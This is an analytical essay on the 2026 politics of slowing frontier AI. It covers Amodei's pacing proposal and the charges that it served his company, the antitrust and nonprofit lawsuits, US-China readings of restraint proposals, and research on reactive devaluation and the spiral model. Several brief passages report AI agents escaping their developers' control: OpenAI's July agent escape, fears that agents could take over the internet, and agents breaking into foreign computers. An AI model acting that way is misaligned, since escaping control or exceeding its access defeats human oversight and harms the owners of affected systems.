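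Sacks responded to Amodei's post by warning that a regulator would become a "DMV for AI", where new models would have to wait in line for approval. (DMVs are the American offices that issue driving licences, and they are notorious for their queues.) Kahn answered that rules can favour large companies and still be worth having. Restaurant chains probably cope with food safety law more easily than family businesses do, yet San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants and the public is better off with the law.

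### The call of 12 September 2026

In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about the threat to humanity, and within days the heads of several leading companies were calling for a slowdown, as Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, recounted. Amodei's essay of 12 September set out three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators a standing place inside it, with access close to an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
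2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Altman spoke for OpenAI, Demis Hassabis for Google DeepMind and Musk for SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI.

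Critics found their best material in the essay's sentence saying that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". In August, a month earlier, Amodei had defended pacing by arguing that it hurts the frontier companies' business. Both statements can be true if "commercial advantage" means the companies' position relative to one another, since companies that slow down together keep their relative positions while all losing some ground to challengers. The August statement is harder to reconcile with an undiminished American lead, because many of the challengers that pacing would help are Chinese.

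Amodei had also changed his mind. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, he had called the idea of even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". In September he gave two reasons for the change. Around the summer, AI had begun to speed up the work of building better AI. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July had persuaded him that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet. He still thought the pause proposed in 2023 would have made little sense, since the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones.

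His explanation is coherent, but so is a less flattering one. In 2023 Anthropic was behind OpenAI. A company looking for any chance to catch up would have welcomed a ceiling at GPT-4's level, so Amodei's rejection of the idea counts against the catch-up charge. By August 2026 Anthropic's rate of sales was more than seven times its level at the end of 2025, and Karpf described the company as winning the race. Amodei had opposed restraint when Anthropic was behind and asked for it when it was ahead, as one would expect if the lock-in charge were true. The new evidence of danger and the new commercial lead emerged in the same few months, so the timing of the call doesn't show which of them moved Amodei.

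The White House quickly questioned the companies' motives. The South Korean news site iNews24 quoted Sacks as saying that nobody should pretend the motive for slowing down was altruistic, and that companies which thought superintelligence dangerous could simply agree not to build it. President Trump also suspected a conspiracy, but asked why the companies' leaders would want rules that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Sacks had earlier complained that strict rules would make Anthropic rich, but if Trump was right about their effect, the companies had a strong commercial reason not to ask for them.

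Another accusation was that a slowdown would help Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public, which both had been preparing to do. iNews24, drawing on an analysis in the *Wall Street Journal*, suggested that spending less on training in a slower race would make their accounts more attractive. In *三巨头支持“放缓”、OpenAI推迟IPO！*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, 张 wrote that "we are slowing down for safety" is easier to sell to investors than "we can't afford to go on".

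Investors' first response gave little support to the theory that the companies were trying to please them before a listing. On one online trading platform, assets linked to OpenAI fell by 7 percent after the announcements and those linked to Anthropic fell by 2.8 percent. The television journalist Deirdre Bosa pointed out that both companies' valuations depend largely on continued progress at the frontier, with open-weight models close behind. Hornstein's *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* reported unease among customers as well. Weekend prices on a single platform prove little, however, and OpenAI's postponement of its share sale on the same day may also have affected them.

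The two companies then acted differently. Randall (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* that Altman said going public would be "ill-advised" in the circumstances, while Anthropic pursued a valuation of $2 trillion. Anthropic sold shares in November. OpenAI may have had financial reasons to wait, however. iNews24 recalled a *New York Times* report from June, before the slowdown debate took off, that OpenAI was already considering a delay because of its valuation. OpenAI also had another reason to want its rivals to slow down, since a company that has had to stop training loses less if others slow down too. It had stopped parts of its training for two weeks after the July incident, and Kahn reports that some of its largest training runs were still on hold in mid-August.

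Anthropic's share sale does not show that its warning was false, because a company that expects the race to continue needs money to stay in it, however worried its leaders are. But the sale makes restraint harder, since shareholders expect growth and judge it every quarter, so a company whose only aim was to slow the race would have had a good reason to wait before selling shares.

In October 2025 Musk endorsed Sacks's accusation against Anthropic, and eleven months later he endorsed Anthropic's proposal. His support was the easiest to give because slower progress at the frontier would help SpaceXAI if it was behind, and agreeing publicly did not commit it to anything.

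Karpf's fundamental objection is that Amodei trusts the AI industry to regulate itself. Amodei had compared the outside evaluators to the supervisors governments place in banks. Karpf replied that bank supervisors have power because the law requires banks to admit them. Without such a law, he argued, the evaluators would be closer to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop fraud at its client Enron. He wanted public agencies to enforce rules and to hold companies liable for the harm their products cause.

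An insincere company leading the race would have made each sacrifice conditional on everyone else making it too. A sincere leader would have done much the same with the second and third steps, because slowing down alone gives a competitor the lead. Only the actions Anthropic took without waiting for others, admitting evaluators and later delaying training by six weeks, can distinguish the two.

### The subscribers' suit and the nonprofits' suit

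Sacks had said that the companies could simply agree among themselves to slow down. On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an unlawful deal to do so. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the plaintiffs say that the deal was made mostly on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed with Amodei's essay, and that the coordination began with the employees' letter in July. They argue that slower progress makes a paid subscription worth less, and they want to represent all other subscribers in the country.

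The plaintiffs oppose an agreement to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". They do not object if a company slows down by itself, and they accept that companies may ask for regulation or for an exemption from antitrust law, the law against restricting competition.

Under American law, competitors may not agree to hold back their products, but each may decide separately to do so. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that similar conduct is not enough to show an agreement. The subscribers therefore need to prove that the four executives' statements of 12 September amounted to an agreement and not just a shared opinion.

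Good intentions would be a weak defence for a sincere agreement to halt AI, which would face the same difficulty under antitrust law as a cartel that used safety as an excuse. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was the danger and said that such arguments belonged before Congress.

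Amodei's essay had already asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", which suggests that he did not think the companies were yet free to hold them. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work. Congress may not grant one. The Republican senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate outside antitrust law.

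Cartels usually hide their agreements, but any agreement between these executives was public. That slightly favours the innocent explanation, though competitors can also coordinate through public announcements. Internal messages would be much better evidence. If the judge lets the case proceed, the plaintiffs can demand documents that show whether executives discussed the slowdown as a way to reduce danger or to cut training costs.

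On 12 November four nonprofits sought nearly the opposite when they asked a state court in San Francisco to stop the same four companies, and Meta, from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The plaintiffs are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. They rely on California's unfair competition law, which lets a court forbid business practices that break other laws, and say the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's computer systems. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists recursive self-improvement and the development of superintelligence among the practices the plaintiffs call unlawful.

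The nonprofits sell no AI models, so neither form of the pretext charge fits them well, although developers outside the case would gain from an order that bound only these five. The nonprofits base much of their argument on the companies' own statements about catastrophic risk. Amodei, for example, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four. If executives made such statements to impress customers or attract regulation, their opponents can now also use them as evidence in court.

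The two suits conflict less than they seem to, because the subscribers object to a private agreement, while the nonprofits want a court order. Such an order would bind all five companies at once, so they would need no agreement among themselves, and none would have to fear that another of the five was continuing. A sincere company might still oppose the order because it believes developers abroad would continue, or because, like Amodei, it wants slower progress rather than a stop.

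By 13 November no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled on the nonprofits' claims. The companies can fight the case on many grounds, such as arguing that a state court lacks the power to stop an industry. But if a company's lawyers argue that the danger is speculative, they will contradict its chief executive's public statements.

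## How the United States and China read each other's proposals for restraint

American critics of Amodei's September essay mostly asked what Anthropic stood to gain from slower progress. Critics in China asked that too, but they cared more about what the United States stood to gain.

### The "Cold War playbook"

On 13 September 2026, the day after the essay appeared, the *Global Times* called it a "Cold War playbook" in an editorial. The tabloid, owned by the Chinese Communist Party's main newspaper, accused Amodei of trying to curb Chinese AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" and to shut China out of global AI governance, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026).

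The Chinese text of the editorial describes the supposed plan in more detail. It says Amodei fears that China would use an American slowdown to overtake the United States, so he would first cut off China's supplies to widen the gap, and only then negotiate a conditional slowdown by both countries. The editorial lists three measures: a ban on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, a crackdown on distillation, and protection of model weights against theft. It accepts that rapid progress in AI carries a danger of losing control of it, and calls this a problem for all humanity, but argues that splitting the world's AI industry in two would make losing control more likely.

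In June, The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* had already applied the phrase to Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which called for democracies to share supply chains and deny them to their adversaries.

China's government responded more mildly than the newspaper. Castillo and Chan (2026), in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, report that when a journalist asked about the essay on 14 September, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports instead that the Commerce Ministry called the essay further proof that the United States seeks technological hegemony. This is probably a mix-up, because Castillo and Chan report that the Commerce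 Ministry was responding to a separate American accusation, made the previous week, that Chinese developers had distilled American models.

Three Chinese researchers commented in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). Xiang Ligang, who follows telecoms policy, said Amodei contradicted himself by admitting that global pacing needs China's cooperation while trying to deny China chips, computing power and models. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who once worked with Amodei, argued that alarm can benefit an AI company, because one whose technology seems to decide the fate of nations becomes "strategic infrastructure", which raises its valuation and keeps newcomers out. But he also said people should take the long-term risks seriously.

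A Party newspaper chose these three, so their agreement is weak evidence of Chinese opinion in general. But Xiang's argument doesn't depend on who makes it, because any reader of the essay can check it. Xiao and Liu Shaoshan made the lock-in charge, and the newspaper supported it by citing Americans, including the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who co-hosts the podcast on which Sacks attacked Anthropic. Some of the case against an American proposal therefore came from American critics of Anthropic.

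In a more careful Chinese analysis published in June, Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), Yao Xu and Guo Borui pointed out that Amodei wanted to ban fully autonomous weapons only inside the United States. They argued that someone concerned for all of humanity would want the ban everywhere, and read the narrower ban as an attempt to please the Trump administration. They also noted that the attempt had failed. The Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic's models badly hurt the company despite its support for Washington's China policy.

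### Why Amodei asked for restraint and chip controls together

The Chinese critics could point to a motive that Amodei had stated openly. In the essay that called for slower progress, he asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". He also wanted action against chip smuggling and against Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad. He predicted that these measures would "slow China's progress enough to widen America's lead significantly" over the next three to five years.

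Amodei's essay also came out at a bad time. Three days earlier, on 9 September, Hu Xijin, a former editor of the *Global Times*, had listed what American officials did the day before. Three security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models. The deputy director of the CIA said that Chinese technology companies were legitimate targets for spying. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China got ahead in AI, nothing else would matter. Hu concluded that Washington was panicking and that China should not expect it to keep to any rules.

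By then, Chinese state media had spent months linking American talk of safety to denial of access. In July, Hu Dingkun argued in the state newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* that Washington was using "safety" to keep the best models for itself and create a technology gap. Hu cited the June order against Anthropic's models and OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 only to government-vetted partners.

Anthropic's own explanation is that a lead gives a country time. Amodei argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* that denying chips to autocracies would give democracies a buffer they could use to build AI more carefully. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic in the Senate, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* favours controls that would secure a lead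 of 12 to 24 months, and argues that such a lead would also help in safety talks with China.

An example shows why Anthropic sees the two demands as one policy, and why China does not. Suppose the United States leads by 8 months and slows to half its normal speed, while China continues at the original American speed. China catches up after 16 months. If chip controls cut China's speed to three-quarters, catching up takes 32 months, so the controls double the time available for safety work. But if the United States never slows down, the same controls widen its lead from 8 months to 20 over four years. The controls would slow China in either case, and China would have only an American promise that the extra time would be used for safety work.

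That makes the essay a poor offer to China, but not a pretext, since Amodei stated his aim openly. He had also defended export controls in an interview with Schneider after DeepSeek's breakthrough in early 2025, long before he called for a slowdown, so he probably did not invent the slowdown as cover for the controls. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding, an American scholar of Chinese technology policy, compares Anthropic's views on China to religious dogma, held with more confidence than the facts support. This is a different accusation from using a pretext, because dogmatic people are usually sincere.

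Some American conservatives also disliked Anthropic's proposals. A commentator in The Daily Wire complained that Anthropic wanted the United States to bind its own industry with safety rules before negotiating with China, and that it was exploiting real geopolitical dangers to entrench itself. Chinese critics had focused on the chip controls instead, but they too thought Anthropic was serving itself.

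Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told Castillo and Chan that it is unclear what cooperation would consist of if the United States wants China's help with frontier safety while restricting its computing power. The essay leaves China with little reason to join except fear of the technology itself, which might be enough if Chinese leaders shared Amodei's estimate of the danger.

### A DeepSeek engineer's warning

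On 13 September Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, published a blog post about life alongside AI systems with superhuman abilities. Zhang (2026) translates long passages from it in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*. Liu writes kernels, the low-level code that makes chips run models efficiently, and expects AI to match him at it within six months to a year. "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race," he wrote. He carries on because other companies would build the same systems if he stopped. American developers give the same reason for not stopping alone.

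Liu Shengyu most fears that a few companies will keep the best AI for themselves. He trusts neither OpenAI nor Anthropic to share it, and wrote that permanent control of the most advanced AI by Anthropic would be as grave as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. He wants powerful models to be cheap and open to everyone. For someone with this view, an American plan to slow down while keeping China behind would leave the best AI with a few companies.

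Zhang found that readers on Chinese technology forums overwhelmingly supported the post. Some called Anthropic "techno-fascist", and others dismissed Amodei's warnings as alarmism. DeepSeek neither endorsed the post nor asked its author to take it down. Commenters on a viral post are not a fair sample of Chinese engineers, but well-known Chinese news outlets also covered the post sympathetically.

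Zhang thinks Chinese observers underestimate how strongly some Americans believe what they say. At a conference in Seoul, Zhang told a Chinese acquaintance who had worked around AI for years that Amodei favours export controls because he thinks democracies should control the most powerful technology. The acquaintance could hardly believe that this was Amodei's only reason. Political analysts in Beijing look for motives in company accounts and opinion polls. Engineers, by contrast, had thought they shared their American colleagues' hopes for AI, and were angry to learn that some of those colleagues saw themselves as fighting a new Cold War.

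If Zhang is right, more assurances of sincerity from Amodei would not help much, because the analysts would not believe them and the engineers object to what he sincerely wants. The engineers' hostility also makes a Chinese counterpart to the July employees' letter less likely. Liu Shengyu shares some of the signatories' dread of the race, but he sees an open Chinese model as part of the solution.

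### The American claim that a slowdown helps China

Some people in the United States have argued since the public debate about an AI pause began that China would use one to catch up. In April 2023 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google who had led a government commission on AI, told the *Australian Financial Review* that a six-month pause would "simply benefit China". The next month John Sherman, then the Pentagon's chief information officer, argued that potential adversaries would not stop if the United States did.

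President Trump took the same view when he dismissed the September 2026 calls for a slowdown. He said that the United States led China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". A leader who believes this has a very large *k* in Grieco's formula, which measures how much a state minds falling behind. Such a leader would reject nearly any agreement that let China gain more than the United States, however much it improved safety.

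Other Americans would accept a joint slowdown but don't think they can get one. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, sets out the argument he often hears:

1. The United States must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control.
2. It can't slow down unless China does.
3. China won't slow down.
4. Therefore the United States can't slow down.

The third step matters most. Thompson, who interviewed a dozen specialists on China and AI, says many intelligent people in the industry rely on a view of China while admitting that they are not experts on it. Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" in his plan was what to do if China and other adversaries refused to slow down.

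People who make the China argument can profit from it too. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how the defence contractors Palantir and Scale AI pressed for more military spending on AI to counter China. Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale won a Pentagon deal worth $249 million in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. As with Anthropic, the profit doesn't show whether the warnings are true.

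The claim that a slowdown helps China is strongest against a long halt that binds only American companies. For a joint halt, the claim also depends on China cheating or the terms favouring China. Schmidt and Sherman were answering a letter that asked "all AI labs" to pause, so their objection depended on a prediction that Chinese labs would ignore the letter. Nobody tested that prediction, because the American labs did not pause either.

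### What China has proposed

China's main proposals call for much less restraint than Amodei's essay does. Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 at a forum for countries in the Belt and Road programme, China's scheme for building infrastructure abroad. The initiative calls for testing AI systems according to their risk and always keeping AI under human control. Hu Dingkun notes that it also urges countries, especially great powers, to be prudent in developing AI for military use.

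The Initiative also declares that all countries have an equal right to develop AI, and it opposes "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. The quoted phrase refers indirectly to American export controls, which Washington had tightened the day before.

Premier Li Qiang presented a 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Many of the points are about spreading AI. China wants countries to build data centres and networks, support open-source models, agree on common technical standards and help developing countries use the technology. On safety, it proposes risk assessments, shared information about threats and plans for responding to emergencies. Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. The Trump administration had published its own AI plan three days earlier,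 with "Winning the Race" in the title.

Neither Chinese document asks anyone to stop or slow AI development, so the charge that China is calling for a halt to catch up does not apply to them. Western suspicion is mostly about who would write the rules and who would benefit from them.

Twenty-nine countries from Asia, Africa, Latin America and Europe signed the agreement on 16 July 2026 to found the proposed organization, as Huanqiu, the *Global Times*' Chinese-language site, reported. The United States did not sign.

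### Positioning and real concern

Some Western analysts see these proposals mainly as a bid for influence. Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, observes that China's framework prioritises sovereignty, state control and cooperation between governments, gives little attention to non-governmental groups, and includes no commitments on some basic rights. Wang also argues that the spread of Chinese models would carry the Party's censorship abroad. ASPI's *AI Under Heaven—01*, the first issue of a newsletter from an Australian defence and strategy institute, likewise treats Chinese AI as a tool of China's international strategy.

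The texts and the market offer some support for this reading. China would gain from an end to export controls, since its developers are short of chips. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes an industry working around limits on computing power in everything from hardware to governance. An international body that promoted open-source AI in poorer countries would help Chinese companies, which make most of the leading open-weight models. Hu Dingkun boasts that Chinese models handle more than 60 percent of the traffic on OpenRouter, an American service that gives customers access to many developers' models, and that African developers strongly prefer them. Common standards could make that position last if China helped write them.

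All this shows that China would benefit, but a government can want to sell AI and also fear it. The main evidence that China's concern is sincere is what its officials tell each other. In 2024 Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, argued in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that worries about catastrophic risk had spread from leading Chinese scientists to the Party's leadership. He cited a major policy decision from that July, in which the leadership called for oversight systems to ensure AI safety.

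The official evidence has grown since. Geopolitical Monitor's *AI with Chinese Characteristics* is hostile to the Party's plans for AI, but it accepts that the Party is conscious of the dangers and cites a September 2025 safety framework that warns of several catastrophic risks. This admission is stronger evidence because it comes from a critic. In a 2026 article, the head of the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency, called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI risks. His article is harder to interpret because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so he may have been thinking of runaway machines, foreign spies or political dissent.

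*What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (November 2026), an essay in the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It also warned that an intelligence explosion, a rapid run of AI systems improving themselves, could threaten human survival. According to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet.

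The *Qiushi* essay is better evidence of Chinese concern than the Initiative or the Action Plan. *Qiushi* tells Party officials how to think about policy, so its readers are mostly Chinese. If China wanted only to impress foreigners or slow down the Americans, a speech abroad would be enough, and frightening its own officials could hold back an industry it wants to expand. The evidence isn't conclusive, since foreign analysts read *Qiushi* closely and the essay appeared in the month of a summit with Trump. It also doesn't show that China would slow down, because American executives have said equally alarming things and kept training larger models.

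### How the two sets of proposals compare

Both the American and the Chinese proposals join restraint to something that benefits their own side.

| Proposal | Restraint | Benefit to the proposer's side |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's essay, September 2026 | Slower progress at the frontier, among democracies and, if possible, with China | Tighter chip controls on China and a wider American lead |
| Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | Human control, risk-based testing and military prudence | An end to American technology controls |
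| Action Plan and new organization, 2025 | Risk assessment and shared information about threats | Open models, common standards and a headquarters in Shanghai |

Each side concentrates on what the other stands to gain from its proposals. Chinese commentators who dismiss Amodei's safety argument because he supports chip controls reason in the same way as Western analysts who dismiss China's because it campaigns against those controls.

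The proposals differ, however, in who backs them and whom they would burden. China's come from its government. Amodei runs a company that was often at odds with the White House, and the president rejected slower progress the day after the essay appeared. Stan noted that Beijing had treated an executive's blog post as though it were White House policy. Beijing was partly right, because Washington already restricted chip sales to China, so the part of the essay that would hurt China was largely existing policy. But no government backed the part that would restrain American companies.

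Amodei offered to slow his own company along with its American rivals, while the Chinese documents ask for no comparable sacrifice from Chinese developers. But Amodei wanted China to be subject to the controls before any talks and without compensation, while China asked the United States to give up an advantage it already had. Either side could try to persuade a doubtful rival by offering restraint without the attached benefit to itself, for instance by negotiating limits on training separately from chip sales. By September 2026 neither government had done so.

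### The talks of autumn 2026

An earlier attempt to talk had run into the same problem. In May 2024, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their first formal dialogue on AI, where the Americans raised China's misuse of the technology and the Chinese raised American restrictions. Six months later, President Joe Biden and Xi agreed on a narrow point, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This didn't require either country to give up chips or market share, and both governments included it in their published accounts of the leaders' meeting.

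The talks between Trump and Xi in autumn 2026 also made most progress where agreement required little of either side. After their September summit, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Such a channel could be useful after an incident like the escape of OpenAI's agents in July. If agents from an American laboratory broke into Chinese computers, Chinese officials might take it for an attack by the US government. The channel would let American officials tell them quickly that it was an accident, though they might not believe it.

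The reporting channel is useful mainly because the two governments can talk about a particular danger without first settling their dispute over chips. Neither government announced a limit on training, and a warning sent through the channel does not oblige the other side to stop anything.

The leaders discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The 2023 Initiative already included that principle, so China conceded nothing by repeating it.

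Bessent went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. Without a text, nobody can tell whether "involved" means that a person must approve each strike or only supervise a system that chooses its own targets. Either government could also later deny making the promise, which would be harder with the 2024 nuclear pledge.

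## Why people discount a rival's offer: reactive devaluation and the spiral model

China had a concrete reason to distrust Amodei's proposal, because he asked for chip controls in the same essay. But people also distrust sincere rivals, and an honest offer to halt AI could fail for either of two reasons. Psychologists have found that people think less of a proposal when they believe an adversary made it, which they call *reactive devaluation*. Scholars of international relations describe a slower process, the *spiral model*, in which each side mistakes the other's defensive steps for hostile ones and responds with similar steps.

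### One arms plan, three authors

While Ronald Reagan was president, the psychologists Stillinger, Epelbaum, Keltner and Ross asked pedestrians in the United States about a plan for drastic cuts in American and Soviet nuclear weapons. They described the same plan to everyone, but told some people that it came from Reagan, others that it came from the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, and the rest that it came from unnamed policy analysts.

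| Supposed author | Thought the plan even-handed or good for the United States |
|---|---|
| Reagan | 90% |
| Policy analysts | 80% |
| Gorbachev | 44% |

Attributing the plan to Reagan instead of the analysts raised its perceived fairness by 10 points, while attributing it to Gorbachev lowered it by 36. These figures don't show whether people wanted their government to sign the plan. The researchers never published the study in a journal. It became famous through Ross's later summaries, which give other psychologists less to check than a journal article would.

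The same group ran another study at Stanford University, where students were pressing the trustees to sell the university's shares in companies doing business in South Africa under apartheid. The students compared two compromises. The university could sell some of the shares at once, or it could promise to sell all of them in two years if apartheid had not ended. Either plan seemed a smaller concession to students who heard that the trustees were about to adopt it. Among students who heard of no offer, 69 percent thought the immediate sale was the bigger concession. The figure was 85 percent among those who heard that the trustees were about to make the promise, and 40 percent among those who heard that they were about to make the immediate sale.

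### Israeli and Palestinian plans

Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002), in *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, tested the effect in an ongoing conflict. They showed Israeli Jews a real peace plan written by Israeli negotiators. Those who thought the Palestinians had written it rated it lower than those who knew it was Israeli. A second study used a Palestinian plan, and both Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs rated it lower when they thought it came from the other side.

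People can discount proposals from political opponents in their own country. The second study also included a proposal credited to Israel's own government, which was then dovish. Jewish hawks thought it relatively bad for Israelis and good for Palestinians, but Jewish doves did not. A third study examined how people interpreted a proposal's wording. A phrase such as "inspections by mutual consent" might look like a sensible safeguard in a plan from one's own side and like a loophole in a plan from an enemy. If so, people who attribute the same plan to different sides understand its terms differently.

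Later experiments found similar effects in other settings. In *Party over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen gave American students descriptions of generous and strict welfare programmes. Without party labels, liberals preferred the generous one and conservatives the strict one. When told which programme their party supported, both groups tended to support it too. They denied that the label had influenced them, but thought it would influence other people, especially their opponents.

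### Why an offer loses value

One explanation is that when a rival makes an offer, people infer that it hides an advantage for the rival. Most people couldn't work out what a complicated arms treaty would do, but they knew Gorbachev was unlikely to propose one that hurt the Soviet Union, so they assumed there was a catch.

Another explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss about twice as strongly as a gain of the same size. If a halt to AI gives a leading country 10 units of safety and takes away 6 units of advantage, leaders who count the loss double will feel 2 units worse off. This helps explain why it is hard to win support for any compromise, but not why the pedestrians' answers depended on who proposed the plan, since it would have removed the same American weapons either way. Loss aversion could produce that difference only if Gorbachev's name made people think of the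 cuts as something the United States was giving up.

People may also want a thing less once they can have it. That fits the Stanford students, who knew the details of both plans and lost interest in whichever one the trustees picked. But inference could also explain their reaction, because the trustees' choice suggested which plan would cost the university less.

### Bias or sound reasoning

People who devalue a rival's offer because of what they infer from its source may be reasoning well, since knowing who supports a proposal is useful when its worth is uncertain. *Preferring balanced vs advantageous peace agreements* (2010), a study of Israeli attitudes to a two-state solution, concedes that it is "not necessarily irrational" to think that what is good for an opponent is bad for oneself. The political scientist Robert Jervis had already made this point in *Hypotheses on Misperception*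 (1968). The psychologist Charles Osgood thought it illogical of Westerners to distrust whatever the Soviets praised, and Jervis replied that anyone who believed the Soviet Union was aggressive had good reason to be wary of its proposals.

The arms study's most famous result does not prove that anyone was biased, because sound reasoning could produce the same numbers. Suppose a pedestrian gives a plan from neutral analysts an 80 percent chance of being fair to the United States. She also thinks Gorbachev would be five times as likely to propose the plan if it favoured his own side than if it were fair. When she hears that he proposed it, she should lower the chance to 44 percent, because the odds that it is fair are now 0.8 to 1.0 (0.2 × 5). The match with the survey is partly luck, since the survey counted people and did not measure any one person's confidence.

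Giving people more information would help separate the two explanations. Someone who uses the author's name to infer what a plan would do should rely on the name less once they understand the plan. Researchers could explain a plan in full, check that people understood it, and only then reveal the author. They could also tell people that a coin toss had decided which name to print. If Gorbachev's name still lowered the ratings, inference could not be the reason.

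The political scientist John Bullock ran a test close to this one in *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate* (2011). When Americans had a fair amount of information about a policy, that information affected their opinions at least as much as their party leaders' positions did. This suggests that much of the source effect comes from ignorance of the details, which is mildly good news for anyone proposing a halt. But Bullock studied domestic policy, and most people would find the rules for inspecting a data centre harder to judge.

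People may be right that a plan is good for a rival but wrong to conclude that it is bad for them. That conclusion follows only if the two sides' interests are opposed, which psychologists call a *fixed pie*. *The effect of news coverage concerning the opponents' reaction to a concession* describes an experiment in which Israeli Jews read news reports about an Israeli proposal. They rated it more highly if they read that the Palestinians had rejected it than if they read that the Palestinians had accepted it, even though a peace proposal is useless unless the other side accepts it. *Preferring balanced vs advantageous peace agreements* found that people can overcome this way of thinking once they understand that a one-sided agreement is unlikely to last.

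A halt to AI is only partly zero-sum. If China gets closer to the United States, the American lead shrinks by the same amount, so Americans have reason to scrutinize a Chinese proposal about where to set the ceiling. But Americans are also safer if China keeps control of its AI systems, so it would be a mistake to reject a Chinese plan for reporting accidents just because China likes it.

Jervis also suggests a way for people to notice their own bias. In the debate over banning nuclear tests, supporters of a ban tended to believe that fallout was very harmful, that more tests would teach scientists little, and that a ban would make peace more likely. Opponents tended to disagree on all three points, although the harm done by fallout has no bearing on what scientists can learn from a test. People considering a halt to AI can ask separately whether the danger is real, whether China would cheat,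 and whether inspectors would catch the cheating. Anyone whose three answers all favour rejecting a halt, or all favour accepting one, should be a little suspicious of them.

### The spiral model

Reactive devaluation can spoil a single offer. The spiral model explains how distrust grows over years, even between states that want nothing from each other except safety. Jervis set it out in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), and an episode from the Korean War shows the steps:

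1. **A step not meant as a threat.** In late 1950, American troops fighting North Korea advanced towards the Yalu River, on the Chinese border. Secretary of State Dean Acheson saw no risk of provoking China, because he thought the Chinese understood that the United States did not threaten them.
2. **A hostile reading.** China's leaders saw an enemy army approaching their border.
3. **A response.** China sent its own troops into the war.
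4. **Apparent confirmation.** American leaders were sure that they had given China no cause for alarm, so they put its intervention down to unremitting hostility.

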